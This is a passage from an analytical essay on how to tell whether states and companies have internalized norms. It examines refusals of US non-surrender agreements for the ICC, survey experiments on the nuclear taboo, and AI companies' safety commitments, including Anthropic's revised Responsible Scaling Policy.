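Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, asked why some states signed and others refused. Her study included states that had never joined the Court. She drew on a record of each country's position kept by a coalition of the Court's supporters, World Bank governance indicators, data on political regimes and human rights, press reports, an interview and correspondence. In her account, American power and the threat of military sanctions are only part of the explanation. Many of the states that refused emphasized the moral value of the Court, and states with a strong rule of law at home emphasized the importance of keeping their commitment.

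She concludes that states' preferences are partly normative, meaning that governments care about what is right as well as about wealth and security. She also concludes that treaties constrain their members as well as screening them. Because both members and non-members were under pressure, each conclusion can be tested separately. A non-member that refuses has no promise to keep, so its refusal is better evidence that it values the Court. The better evidence that promises bind comes from members that refuse despite having doubts about the Court.

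How much we can infer from a refusal depends on what the government stood to lose, which varied enormously. The law exempted Norway and Germany as NATO members, and Australia as a favored ally. These governments risked irritating Washington but not losing military aid, so their refusals are closer to the table's case of sparing worthless boats. This matters because the Court's warmest public supporters were mostly European. Costa Rica was not exempt and did refuse, but it had abolished its army in 1948. More persuasive evidence comes from poorer members that depended on American military help.

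Nooruddin and Payton's results also fit Kelley's argument least well for those members. They find that relative power and dependency help explain which governments gave in, while alliances and security ties seem to matter less than scholars had believed. Whether a government refused evidently depended on what it stood to lose. This does not disprove internalization, because a government may value a rule and still value its army more, but it does show that for many governments w was small compared with what Washington could offer or take away.

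### European pressure

European institutions also put pressure on governments. The European Union adopted a common position on the agreements in September 2002, after Romania, then a candidate for membership, had signed one and been publicly rebuked. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly passed resolutions against the agreements, and a joint assembly of European parliamentarians and their counterparts from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries passed a resolution on the Court in Brazzaville in 2003. For a candidate country, the prospect of joining the European Union was worth far more than American military aid. Its refusal to sign may therefore show only that the EU could make a larger threat than the United States. If half of the governments that cared nothing for the Court would have refused because of European pressure, a refusal raises our belief that a government was committed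 to the Court from 50 to 55 percent, as with the merchants.

This explanation works well for central Europe and less well for Africa. Almost all of the 47 African countries had the same kind of aid and trade relationship with the European Union and had heard the same objections from it, yet 37 signed. Zambia signed and its neighbor Tanzania did not, so European pressure would have to have been much stronger in Tanzania to explain the difference. But the amount of European aid did vary, and each government could weigh it against American aid, so the comparison weakens the European explanation without ruling it out.

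Even where European pressure was decisive, Europe's position still needs explaining. Governments with nothing to fear from the Court made diplomatic efforts to protect it. They may have wanted a counterweight to American power or believed in the Court. If they believed in it, a Bulgarian or Latvian refusal resulted from a norm that others had internalized.

### Reputation and the rule of law

A government might also refuse because signing would make it look unreliable. On Guzman's theory, other states would conclude that it abandons commitments under pressure, and would ask more of it in later negotiations. Reputation explains why members had more reason to refuse than non-members, since a non-member broke no promise by signing. It also explains why some governments signed quietly. A press article in Kelley's references reports that Botswana, a member of the Court, denied signing for days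 before admitting it. A government that believed the agreement was lawful and unobjectionable would have had little reason to deny signing it.

Kelley's finding about the rule of law doesn't clearly favor acceptance over reputation. In a country where courts are independent and officials are used to obeying them, ministers may have come to believe that promises should be kept. But they also face judges who may strike down the agreement, a press that will publish it and voters who may punish them for it. Those pressures can lead even a minister who privately thinks the Court a nuisance to refuse the agreement. Foreign investors may also expect more of a government with a good legal record, so it has more reputation to lose.

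Research on extradition has the same ambiguity. *Defending Core Values* argues that states more committed to human rights and legal fairness cooperate less in handing over wanted persons, for fear of breaching those values. Such a state gives up some help in fighting crime to keep its principles. But the article adds that a breach might bring domestic resistance and backlash, and a government that feared only the backlash would refuse the same extraditions. To separate the two motives, we would need to look at requests that the public never heard about.

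A rival explanation has little to do with law. The campaign coincided with the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when saying no to the United States was popular in many countries. Kelley herself had written in 2005 about states that withheld cooperation to balance American power. The American request made complying with the Rome Statute attractive to a president who could win votes at home by refusing to sign. He would naturally describe his refusal in terms of justice rather than popularity.

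### Why governments had joined in the first place

Whether refusal hurt a government also depends on what it had wanted from the Court. Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, argue that some governments joined to constrain themselves. A government that has just been through a civil war may want peace, but rebels won't believe its promise to stop committing atrocities, since atrocities may look useful again the next time it feels threatened. By joining the Court, the government exposes its own leaders to prosecution, which makes breaking the promise riskier for them. A country whose own courts and elections already hold leaders to account has less need to constrain itself this way, and if it has recently been at war, it also has more to fear from the Court.

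They tested the theory on 189 countries from 1998 to 2007, using a model that estimates how quickly different kinds of state ratify. The table sets the rate at 1 for states that had no civil war between 1990 and 1997 and that Freedom House, an American organization that grades political rights, classed as not free.

| | No civil war, 1990–97 | Civil war, 1990–97 |
|---|---|---|
| **Free or partly free** | 12.6 | 0.37 |
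| **Not free** | 1 | 2.8 |

The pattern fits the theory. Unfree states that had been through a civil war ratified nearly three times as fast as peaceful unfree ones, and freer states with a recent war were the slowest of all. The figure for peaceful free states depends heavily on the measure, falling to 2.6 when Simmons and Danner sort countries by the rule of law instead of by freedom.

Later work suggests that autocrats join the Court to gain an advantage over their rivals. Johns and Parente (2024), in *The Politics of Punishment*, argue that dictators facing strong domestic competition join because membership restrains their opponents' violence more than their own. Hashimoto (2019), in *Autocratic Consent to International Law*, argues that autocrats can obstruct their own prosecution and use the Court to deter rivals. Simmons and Danner give two reasons to doubt views of this kind. First,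 governments in the middle of a civil war, which would gain most from using the Court against rebels, were not especially quick to ratify. Second, a government can refer only a whole conflict to the Court, so when Uganda referred the crimes of a rebel group, the prosecutor announced that he would look at all crimes in the region.

On any of these accounts, a post-war government could sign the American agreement without losing what it joined the Court for. Its promise not to massacre its own citizens is aimed at its rebels and voters, and exempting Americans leaves that promise intact. Simmons and Danner name Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Peru as examples of states that should want to bind themselves. Afghanistan and Congo signed the American agreement, as the theory would suggest, but Peru refused. Congo's signature is therefore poor evidence that it took its commitment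 to the Court lightly, and explaining Peru's refusal requires some further motive.

Simmons and Danner think that many peaceful democracies supported the Court on principle, but these states joined knowing that the chance of surrendering one of their own citizens was "effectively zero". Observers could therefore learn little from their joining about how much they would sacrifice for the Court. They might have learned more from the American request if Congress hadn't exempted most of these states from the penalty for refusing.

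Simmons and Danner also show why Kelley's evidence about stated reasons needs care. They looked for motives in the official record on ratification, found mostly bland remarks about ending impunity and restoring justice, and decided to study what governments did instead. Two of the delegates they quote expressed similar support for international justice, but their governments acted differently. Lesotho's delegate declared in 2002 that respect for the rule of law requires punishing those who commit cruelties, and Lesotho was still refusing the American agreement in 2007. Sierra Leone's delegate praised the "crucial role of international criminal justice" in ending conflict, and Sierra Leone signed the agreement in 2003. Reasons given for refusing a request under threat are somewhat better evidence than conference speeches, because refusing carries a risk. But a government that refuses out of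 pride or under European pressure also has every reason to mention the Court's moral value.

In a supplementary test, Simmons and Danner found that states with a non-surrender agreement with the United States were roughly twice as likely to join the Court. They warn that causation could run either way, since Washington had more reason to seek an agreement with a member. Some governments may have signed to placate Washington and then felt free to join. For them, the agreement was a concession that allowed them to commit, so it would be wrong to count it as a betrayal.

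### What refusal showed, and what the same governments did later

The case is fairly strong evidence that treaty commitments constrain states. Dozens of governments refused an explicit request from the most powerful state in the world, and some gave up military aid as a result. Mearsheimer's view that institutions have very little influence of their own doesn't lead us to expect this, because without the Rome Statute there would have been nothing to refuse. Governments that cited their commitment may have cared about the promise, their reputation or their own courts, but a treaty can constrain states in all of these ways, and Keohane would have accepted any of them.

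The case is weaker as evidence of internalization. Several poor, dependent members with little to gain from Europe refused, which is better explained by acceptance of a norm than by self-interest. But it is unclear which norm they accepted. A government may think that war criminals should face trial whoever they are, in which case it has internalized the Court's norm. Or it may have no opinion about war criminals and simply think that promises should be kept. It has then internalized the norm that treaties bind, and would have resisted just as firmly over a fisheries agreement.

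Some of these governments faced another test within a few years. In 2009 the Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and the African Union told its members not to cooperate. Kenya, which had refused to sign the American agreement, received him as a guest in August 2010. South Africa, which had also refused, let him fly home from a summit in Johannesburg in June 2015 although its own High Court had ordered the government to stop him. Botswana, which had signed the agreement, publicly disagreed with the African Union and said it would honor the warrant, but al-Bashir never visited.

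Kenya joined the Court only in March 2005, so its refusal did not put American military aid at risk until then. If we count its continued refusal after joining as costly compliance and its hosting of the 2010 visit as a costly breach, the invented numbers give a probability of internalization of 86 percent after the refusal and 73 percent after the visit. If domestic politics made refusing easy, so that half of the governments with no attachment to the Court would also have refused, the probabilities fall to 55 and 35 percent. The visit makes this second reading more plausible, because it suggests that Kenya's government found it easier to defy Washington than to defy its neighbors. In South Africa the judges and the cabinet took opposite sides, so the question of whether "South Africa" had accepted the rule has no single answer.

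States now face other risks when they support the International Criminal Court. In November 2024, according to a news report listed in the ICC Forum's *Background Materials*, Senator Lindsey Graham threatened to sanction American allies that arrested the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The United States has also punished the Court's staff, and on 18 December 2025 it sanctioned two more judges after they voted against an Israeli appeal, as the Fordham International Law Journal's *Sanctioning the Bench* recounts. Russia has issued warrants for Court officials. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025) describes the period as the greatest challenge of the Court's 23 years.

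Human Rights Watch (2025) counts the arrest and surrender of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte among the developments that affirm the International Criminal Court's role. His surrender is weak evidence that the Philippine government has accepted the Court's rules, because President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had by then fallen out with the Duterte family and gained from his removal. Mongolia had faced a harder choice in September 2024, when Vladimir Putin, whom the Court wanted for the deportation of Ukrainian children, came on a state visit. Mongolia is a member of the Court but imports nearly all its fuel from Russia, and it did not arrest him.

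## What opinion experiments on nuclear weapons show about internalized norms

Researchers can apply the four behavioral tests only where a government was tempted to break a rule and someone recorded what it did. The rule against using nuclear weapons offers few such cases. No state has exploded one in war since August 1945, so every government has the same record of compliance since then. Political scientists have therefore begun studying what people say they would approve of. They mostly use survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same story and the researcher compares their answers.

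### Two explanations for eighty years of restraint

Deterrence is the obvious explanation for the record of non-use, since a state that uses a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed rival can expect one in return. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that Americans also came to regard these weapons as so abhorrent that using them was hardly thinkable. Her best evidence comes from wars against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind, such as the Vietcong. A rationalist can answer that such enemies had nuclear-armed patrons, that guerrillas make poor targets, or that Washington didn't want to encourage other states to use the bomb.

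In Tannenwald's account, Eisenhower held back from using nuclear weapons in Korea partly because he worried about how people at home and abroad would react. Like the admiral who lets a valuable boat go because neutral merchants are watching, a president with that worry need not accept the norm himself, but must believe that others do. So it matters whether the public really has internalized a norm against nuclear use.

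Earlier polls suggested that Americans had internalized a norm against using nuclear weapons. Just after the war, 85 percent approved of Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by 2015 only 45 percent did, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But people give up nothing by condemning a decision made seventy years earlier, and the pollsters hadn't asked anyone to choose between using the bomb and saving American soldiers' lives.

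### The laboratory in Syria

For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In the story, American commanders compare a conventional strike with a nuclear one and expect about the same number of civilian deaths from each. The nuclear strike always has a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varies between groups.

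| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About one in five |
| 70% | 90% | About two in five |
| 45% | 90% | About half |

Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that support for using them depends largely on their military usefulness. The middle and bottom rows of the table support the claim about usefulness. If the public held a taboo in the strict sense, the numbers would have been low in every row.

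It is less clear that the aversion is weak. When the two strikes were equally effective and equally deadly, about four in five people chose the conventional one, so most of them saw something wrong with the nuclear strike apart from its immediate results. About half still preferred the conventional strike when it was only half as likely to stop al-Qaeda from getting a bomb.

We can put this in the same terms as the fishing boats. Let B be how much a respondent wants the laboratory destroyed, g the extra chance of success that the nuclear strike offers, P the harm the respondent expects from setting a precedent, and w, as before, the weight of the norm itself. The respondent prefers the nuclear strike if

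gB > w + P.

Suppose B is 100 for everybody. The values of g in the three rows are 0, 0.20 and 0.45, so gB is 0, 20 and 45. About a fifth of the sample then has a total w + P between 0 and 20, about a tenth between 20 and 45, and about half above 45. The experiment therefore gives a rough measure of the aversion, but it measures w and P together, and only w is internalization.

### Why fear of precedent counts as interest

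Press and colleagues also examined why people opposed nuclear use. Opponents seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is a self-interested reason, like that of a navy that spares the enemy's fishing boats to protect its own. A respondent who opposed nuclear use for this reason would stop objecting if she became certain that nobody would follow the American example.

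The answer still counts against the strongest form of the critique. People can fear breaking a precedent only if they think other governments' restraint depends partly on a shared expectation. Tannenwald later acknowledged that rationalist approaches could easily accept a taboo as a social convention, given how destructive the weapons are. On that view, the norm affects conduct the way the rule about lanterns does, and nobody needs to have internalized it.

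Someone who simply finds nuclear weapons horrifying may cite precedent because it sounds like a serious reason. Researchers could check this by changing the story so that no other government could ever learn what caused the explosion. Opposition that came from P should then mostly disappear, while opposition that came from w should remain. Respondents might not believe the story, but it lets researchers set P to zero, and historians won't find a real case where P was certainly zero.

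### A war with Iran and the price of a strike

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) used a scenario designed to resemble Truman's choice. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 (Stanford News, 2017). In their news story, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

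In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent of respondents approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to avoid a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Almost 60 percent still approved when the bomb would kill two million civilians, which raised the number killed for each soldier saved from 5 to 100.

Approval is an easier standard to meet than preference. Sagan and Valentino also asked people which option they preferred, and about 56 percent chose the bomb when the expected toll was 100,000 deaths, compared with about 48 percent when it was two million. Some respondents evidently would have chosen the ground war themselves but would still have approved of a president who used the bomb. Approval is therefore more useful for judging whether the public restrains presidents, and preference for judging what people have internalized.

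In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story mentioned no American deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50 percent when it mentioned 40,000 American deaths. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. They take the rise as evidence against a taboo.

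The rise counts against an absolute prohibition, but refusals aren't necessarily evidence of a nuclear norm. A respondent who gives every life the same weight will refuse the bomb in all of these versions, because even 40,000 is fewer than 100,000, and would refuse a conventional bombing raid with the same death toll just as firmly. The Syrian experiment is a better test of a nuclear norm because it compares a nuclear strike with an equally deadly conventional one.

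Support for the strike is harder to explain by military usefulness alone. More than 20 percent preferred to kill 100,000 civilians, or even two million, to save 100 soldiers in a war that the United States was going to win anyway. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who endorsed at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who endorsed one or none. A cost-benefit model can explain this pattern only if it counts punishment as a benefit.

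The answers were also less stable than w is supposed to be. Later in the same survey, Slovic and colleagues offered all three options at once. Although nothing about the war had changed, about a fifth of the people who had chosen the 100,000-death strike changed their minds, with 11.6 percent switching to the bomb that would kill two million and 9.3 percent to the ground war. Some of the norm's apparent weakness may therefore reflect weakly held opinions on a subject most people seldom think about.

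### When another country uses the bomb

*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) reports three experiments in the United States and one in India that tested whether people judge nuclear use by the act or by who commits it. The experiments used versions of the earlier stories in which the attacker was the respondent's own country, an ally or partner, or a country that was neither. American planners had long assumed that foreigners would be less forgiving. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, predicted that many people in Western Europe would doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just.

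Schwartz found no significant difference between nuclear strikes by a respondent's own country and those by an ally, either in approval or in how moral people thought them. Support was lower when the attacker was neither, but he found the same drop for conventional attacks. People were more suspicious of any force used by outsiders, rather than applying a norm against nuclear weapons only to them.

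His explanation comes from a psychological theory that people who support violence usually think it morally right, often because it protects their own group. If he is correct, some people favor a nuclear strike out of moral conviction rather than a calculation of its advantages. They may have internalized a duty to protect their own side that outweighs whatever they feel about the weapon.

Other experiments have found more resistance to nuclear use. Schwartz reports that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO, and that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed striking first against Russia or North Korea. He considers these easy tests of the norm, because the targets could hit back. Researchers have also lowered support for nuclear use by reminding people of ethical rules or vividly describing what a bomb does to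 civilians. People who were reminded of the rules may hold a norm that they don't apply automatically, which would fall short of Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, or they may have noticed what the researcher wanted to hear.

### Whether an internalized norm must be absolute

Skeptics infer from these results that there is no nuclear taboo. If a taboo is a prohibition that nobody would consider breaking, they are right about the American public. Tannenwald herself includes absoluteness in her description of a taboo, and the political scientist Harald Müller has written that a taboo permits no exceptions. An absolute taboo would make w infinite in the inequality above, and nobody with an infinite w would switch to supporting the nuclear strike because the conventional strike had become less reliable.

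But an internalized rule is only one reason for action, and other reasons can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner will break that promise if she has to take an injured stranger to hospital. This doesn't show that promises mean nothing to her, as breaking them whenever she felt like staying at home would. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery make a similar point about killing, which most people regard as forbidden but still accept in self-defense.

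People can therefore internalize a norm and still break it for a large enough benefit, so to learn how strong the norm is we have to ask what kind of benefit that takes and how large it must be. A norm may be strong even if people would break it to save tens of thousands of lives, but it is weak if they would break it to save a little money or because a headline changed. If we ignore P, the Syrian results look more like the first case for about half the sample. Respondents in the Iranian scenario who would kill two million people to save 100 soldiers show little sign of any norm.

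Defenders of a conditional taboo still have to name its exceptions in advance. If they allow nuclear use when the nation's survival is at stake, for instance, the Iranian scenario is a fair test of their view, because the United States is winning in it and its survival is not at risk.

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, who commonly supported both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. It cites Sagan and Valentino's figure of nearly 60 percent alongside another study in which 65 percent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear arms by treaty. The two attitudes are compatible, just as a homeowner may want the government to ban handguns and still be ready to use his own on a burglar while they are legal. But if a person's support for a ban doesn't affect what she would do in a war, it isn't evidence that she has internalized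 a rule against using nuclear weapons.

### An objection to the contest itself

Most of these experiments test whether a rationalist or a normative explanation better accounts for restraint. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, object that each side contains several explanations, which can make opposite predictions. Their example is precision weapons. The warhead on an American Minuteman missile has a yield of 300 kilotons and may land 200 meters from its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to 0.3 kilotons and may land within five meters. By one estimate they cite, an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minutemen and perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons.

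| What holds governments back | Effect of precision weapons on the chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| The cost of retaliation | Rises, because limited strikes may provoke less retaliation |
| The credibility of threats to retaliate | Falls, because an enemy will more readily believe such threats |
| A taboo on nuclear weapons as such | Little change, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |
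| The rule against harming civilians | Rises, because fewer civilians would die |
| Arguments over which norm applies | Depends on who wins the argument |

The third and fourth rows matter most for internalization. An official who has fully internalized the rule against killing civilians might, for that very reason, approve of a small nuclear strike on a remote silo, while another who accepts the nuclear taboo might refuse. A survey that scores the first official as lacking norms is wrong about her. Goddard and Larkin acknowledge that the experiments often separate these two norms, but their main complaint is that researchers ignore how people choose among competing norms and how they argue about what each one means. Respondents who support nuclear use often appeal to self-defense, which is itself a norm.

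They are right that support for a strike does not prove that a person has no norms. But their account could explain either answer after the fact as the result of a conflict between norms, and they concede that the outcome of such conflicts is uncertain. Researchers could test the account by separately measuring people's commitment to self-defense, civilian protection and nuclear restraint, then predicting which would determine their answer in a scenario they hadn't yet seen.

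### Publics and the people who decide

Even a perfect opinion survey would measure the views of people who don't order nuclear strikes. Tannenwald describes three ways a norm can restrain a president: through his own conscience, through opinion at home, and through opinion abroad. Sagan concludes from the Iranian scenario that the American public is unlikely to be a serious constraint, and Schwartz's results suggest that the publics of allied countries might not be one either. If both are right, restraint depends much more on the conscience of the few people who make the decision, and public surveys give no direct information about them.

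The surveys also do not show that presidents know what the public would tolerate. A president who wrongly believes that voters would never forgive him for using nuclear weapons is restrained by that belief, and he might have formed it from the same polls about Hiroshima that misled scholars.

Experiments on elites are rare because senior officials are few and busy. One of the best is about trade. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) recruited 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' relevant experience, among them former members of Congress, trade negotiators and executives. Each participant read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to sign it. A randomly chosen group read that an independent body would promptly punish violators, and the others read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. Everyone was then told there was a 50 percent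 chance that the United States would fail to comply, and answered again.

At first, 61 of the 95 elites put their chance of signing above 60 percent. After the warning, only 36 did. The average fell by about 15 percentage points. Adding formal punishment made the drop only about 3 points larger, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So these elites didn't like making promises their country might break, even when no institution would punish the breach.

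That sounds like an internalized norm of keeping promises, but Hafner-Burton and colleagues favor an explanation based on reputation and reciprocity. They measured patience by asking participants to choose between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. Reluctance to sign increased by about 11 points more among the most patient participants than among the least patient. We would expect this if they were worried about losses in the distant future. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also allow that patient people may be more likely to adopt norms of compliance, in which case the pattern would also fit acceptance.

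The design can't separate these motives, because the researchers reminded every participant that a default could damage the country's credibility. They reasonably wanted everyone to have the same risk in mind, but this meant that P was never zero. A version in which a default would stay secret from other governments would have given more evidence about w.

An elite sample therefore answers only part of the objection that members of the public are not leaders. Elite respondents know something about the subject, but their choice is still hypothetical, and in this study it was about signing a trade treaty rather than breaking a rule in wartime. An official who refuses to make a doubtful promise may still break one that has become hard to keep. War games come closer to a real decision because the players have to respond to events under pressure. Goddard and Larkin cite Reid Pauly's study of American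 games held between 1958 and 1972, in which players worried about retaliation and about getting a reputation as warmongers. Both are fears of consequences, although the second would make no sense unless somebody disapproved of nuclear war.

### What asking can reveal and what it can't

In a survey experiment, the researcher decides which temptation each participant faces. This is a major advantage over the records of treaties and wars, since governments choose which treaties to join. Participants don't choose which version of the Syrian story they read, so differences between the groups come from the story or from chance. The researcher can also vary one thing at a time, such as the number of soldiers at risk, whereas in a real war the stakes, the enemy's strength and the chance of discovery all change together.

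Conduct is better evidence than survey answers of what people will give up. Respondents don't have to write to the families of 20,000 dead soldiers if they reject the bomb, or live with having killed 100,000 people if they accept it. We can't say in which direction this distorts their answers. But conduct also reflects standing orders, legal advice and the willingness of subordinates to obey, which can restrain a government whose leader would have given a hawkish answer.

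Surveys are least suited to detecting the kind of norm Tannenwald described, in which people don't consider using nuclear weapons at all, because asking about a nuclear strike puts the option in front of them. Researchers could instead describe the laboratory in Syria, ask what the United States should do, and count how many people suggest a nuclear weapon unprompted. Goddard and Larkin cite findings that the usual surveys also shape participants' views of nuclear weapons, and they fear that questions about precise, lawful-sounding strikes could make people more willing to accept such strikes.

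## AI companies' safety commitments when they conflict with commercial interest

Few government promises about artificial intelligence have required any sacrifice yet. But the leading AI companies began publishing safety rules for themselves in 2023, and in 2026 some of those rules began to slow them down and cost them money. Companies therefore already provide the kind of evidence that the behavioral tests require, which is how they act when tempted to break their rules.

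Some of the reasoning about states doesn't carry over to companies. No state can rewrite a treaty alone, but a company writes its own safety policy and can amend it as soon as its board agrees. A company that always amends a rule just before breaking it has a perfect record of compliance, so an observer has to follow changes to the policy as well as the company's conduct. Companies also answer to courts and regulators. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public, and no agency has that power over a state's navy. Competitors can also drive a cautious company out of business, while rivals rarely destroy a cautious state.

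A company's interest is easier to measure than a state's because revenue, release dates and investors' valuations are recorded. But people within a company have different motives. Founders with enough control can put their convictions ahead of profit, and employees who dislike a decision can resign and explain why.

### How much of what companies promised was new

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and others joined later. Their promises included testing models before release, helping people recognize AI-generated content, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the signatories using public information. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.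 The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. Joining such a body is one way to keep the promise to share information, so membership itself may have raised their scores.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a finding that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. If companies kept only the promises that suited them, we would expect the opposite, since a stolen model helps competitors. The low score probably means that companies disclose little about their security rather than neglect it. Scores based on public information miss hidden compliance, just as the Soviet Union's record under the Biological Weapons Convention did not show its secret breaches. The White House set up no body to monitor the commitments, and much of their wording is too vague to establish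 what would count as keeping them.

The next promises were more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

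For some signatories, the promise to publish lacked what Downs and colleagues call depth, because it didn't require them to do more than they would have done anyway. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments matched steps it had already taken, and it had adopted its own framework the year before. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted one within months. The pledge required more of companies without a framework, and eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still hadn't published one by late 2025. This looks like screening, where a pledge attracts companies already inclined to comply, though the other nine companies that published may have done so because of the pledge. Some may also have been preparing for laws in California and the European Union that were beginning to require such documents.

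The promise to hold back a dangerous model went beyond anyone's existing practice, but each company chose its own thresholds and so decided how much it had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation, and the scores were low. They found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about adherence and recommends that companies hire outside reviewers.

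### What each explanation predicts

There are several possible explanations for the companies' conduct in 2026 under the rule that a company shouldn't train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The table lists what each explanation predicts, so that nobody has to choose one after seeing the conduct.

| Explanation | What the company does when the rule becomes expensive |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of the rule | Keeps it at some cost, even if competitors don't and nobody outside would find out |
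| Legal exposure | Keeps the promises it has published, and publishes fewer firm ones |
| Customers' trust | Corrects faults that customers would notice, and spends less on the rest |
| Reciprocity | Keeps the rule while it expects competitors to keep it |
| A burden on competitors | Campaigns for rules that cost others more, and gains nothing by restraining itself alone |

The reciprocity explanation applies the cooperation model to companies instead of navies. Several of these explanations can be true of the same company at once, and an episode may rule out one without giving us much evidence about the others.

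### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its first Responsible Scaling Policy and required higher-level safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outrun its safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the required safeguards were those that would keep risk at an acceptable level. The requirement therefore did not depend on what competitors did.

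Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

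Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to skip precautions. The condition about a lead is also hard to meet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model it released in November beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. Companies this close will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

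Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement the same day. It had met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 at "reasonable costs", but it thought the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. As an example, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which calls the security needed against the most capable states "currently not possible". It also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

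The policy adds that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. Suppose three companies each add to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, a careful one by 1 percentage point and two careless ones by 5 points each, for a total of about 11. If the careful company stops, some of its customers and staff move to the others. The pause then lowers the total only if this move adds less than half a point to the risk from each careless company. An increase of 1 point each would raise the total to 12, while an increase of 0.2 points each would leave it at 10.4.

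A company that cared only about preventing catastrophes would continue in the first case and pause in the second. Anthropic's announcement contains no estimate of this quantity. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, since it supports what investors would want anyway. The new policy does make the argument somewhat harder to misuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors, it must publish the comparison and get approval from both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

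Anthropic bore no cost in this episode, but it avoided one that it expected to face later, which could have been as large as an indefinite halt. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". An admiralty would be doing much the same if it removed the fishing-boat rule from its standing orders when it heard that the price of boats was about to rise.

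The revision is strong evidence that Anthropic had not internalized the rule against training without safeguards in the strict sense of treating it as a reason in itself. A company that had would have kept the rule whatever its competitors did, at least until the temptation to break it arrived. Anthropic may still care a great deal about the rule's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes, but a company that cares only about the purpose will drop the rule when it seems to stop helping.

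Reciprocity fits the new text best, since both promises to delay depend on what competitors do. It may fit the old text too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy remembered more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy did bind the company in this way. Those employees may have accepted the rule as binding while their leaders regarded it as conditional, so Anthropic, like South Africa's judges and cabinet, may not have had a single attitude to the rule.

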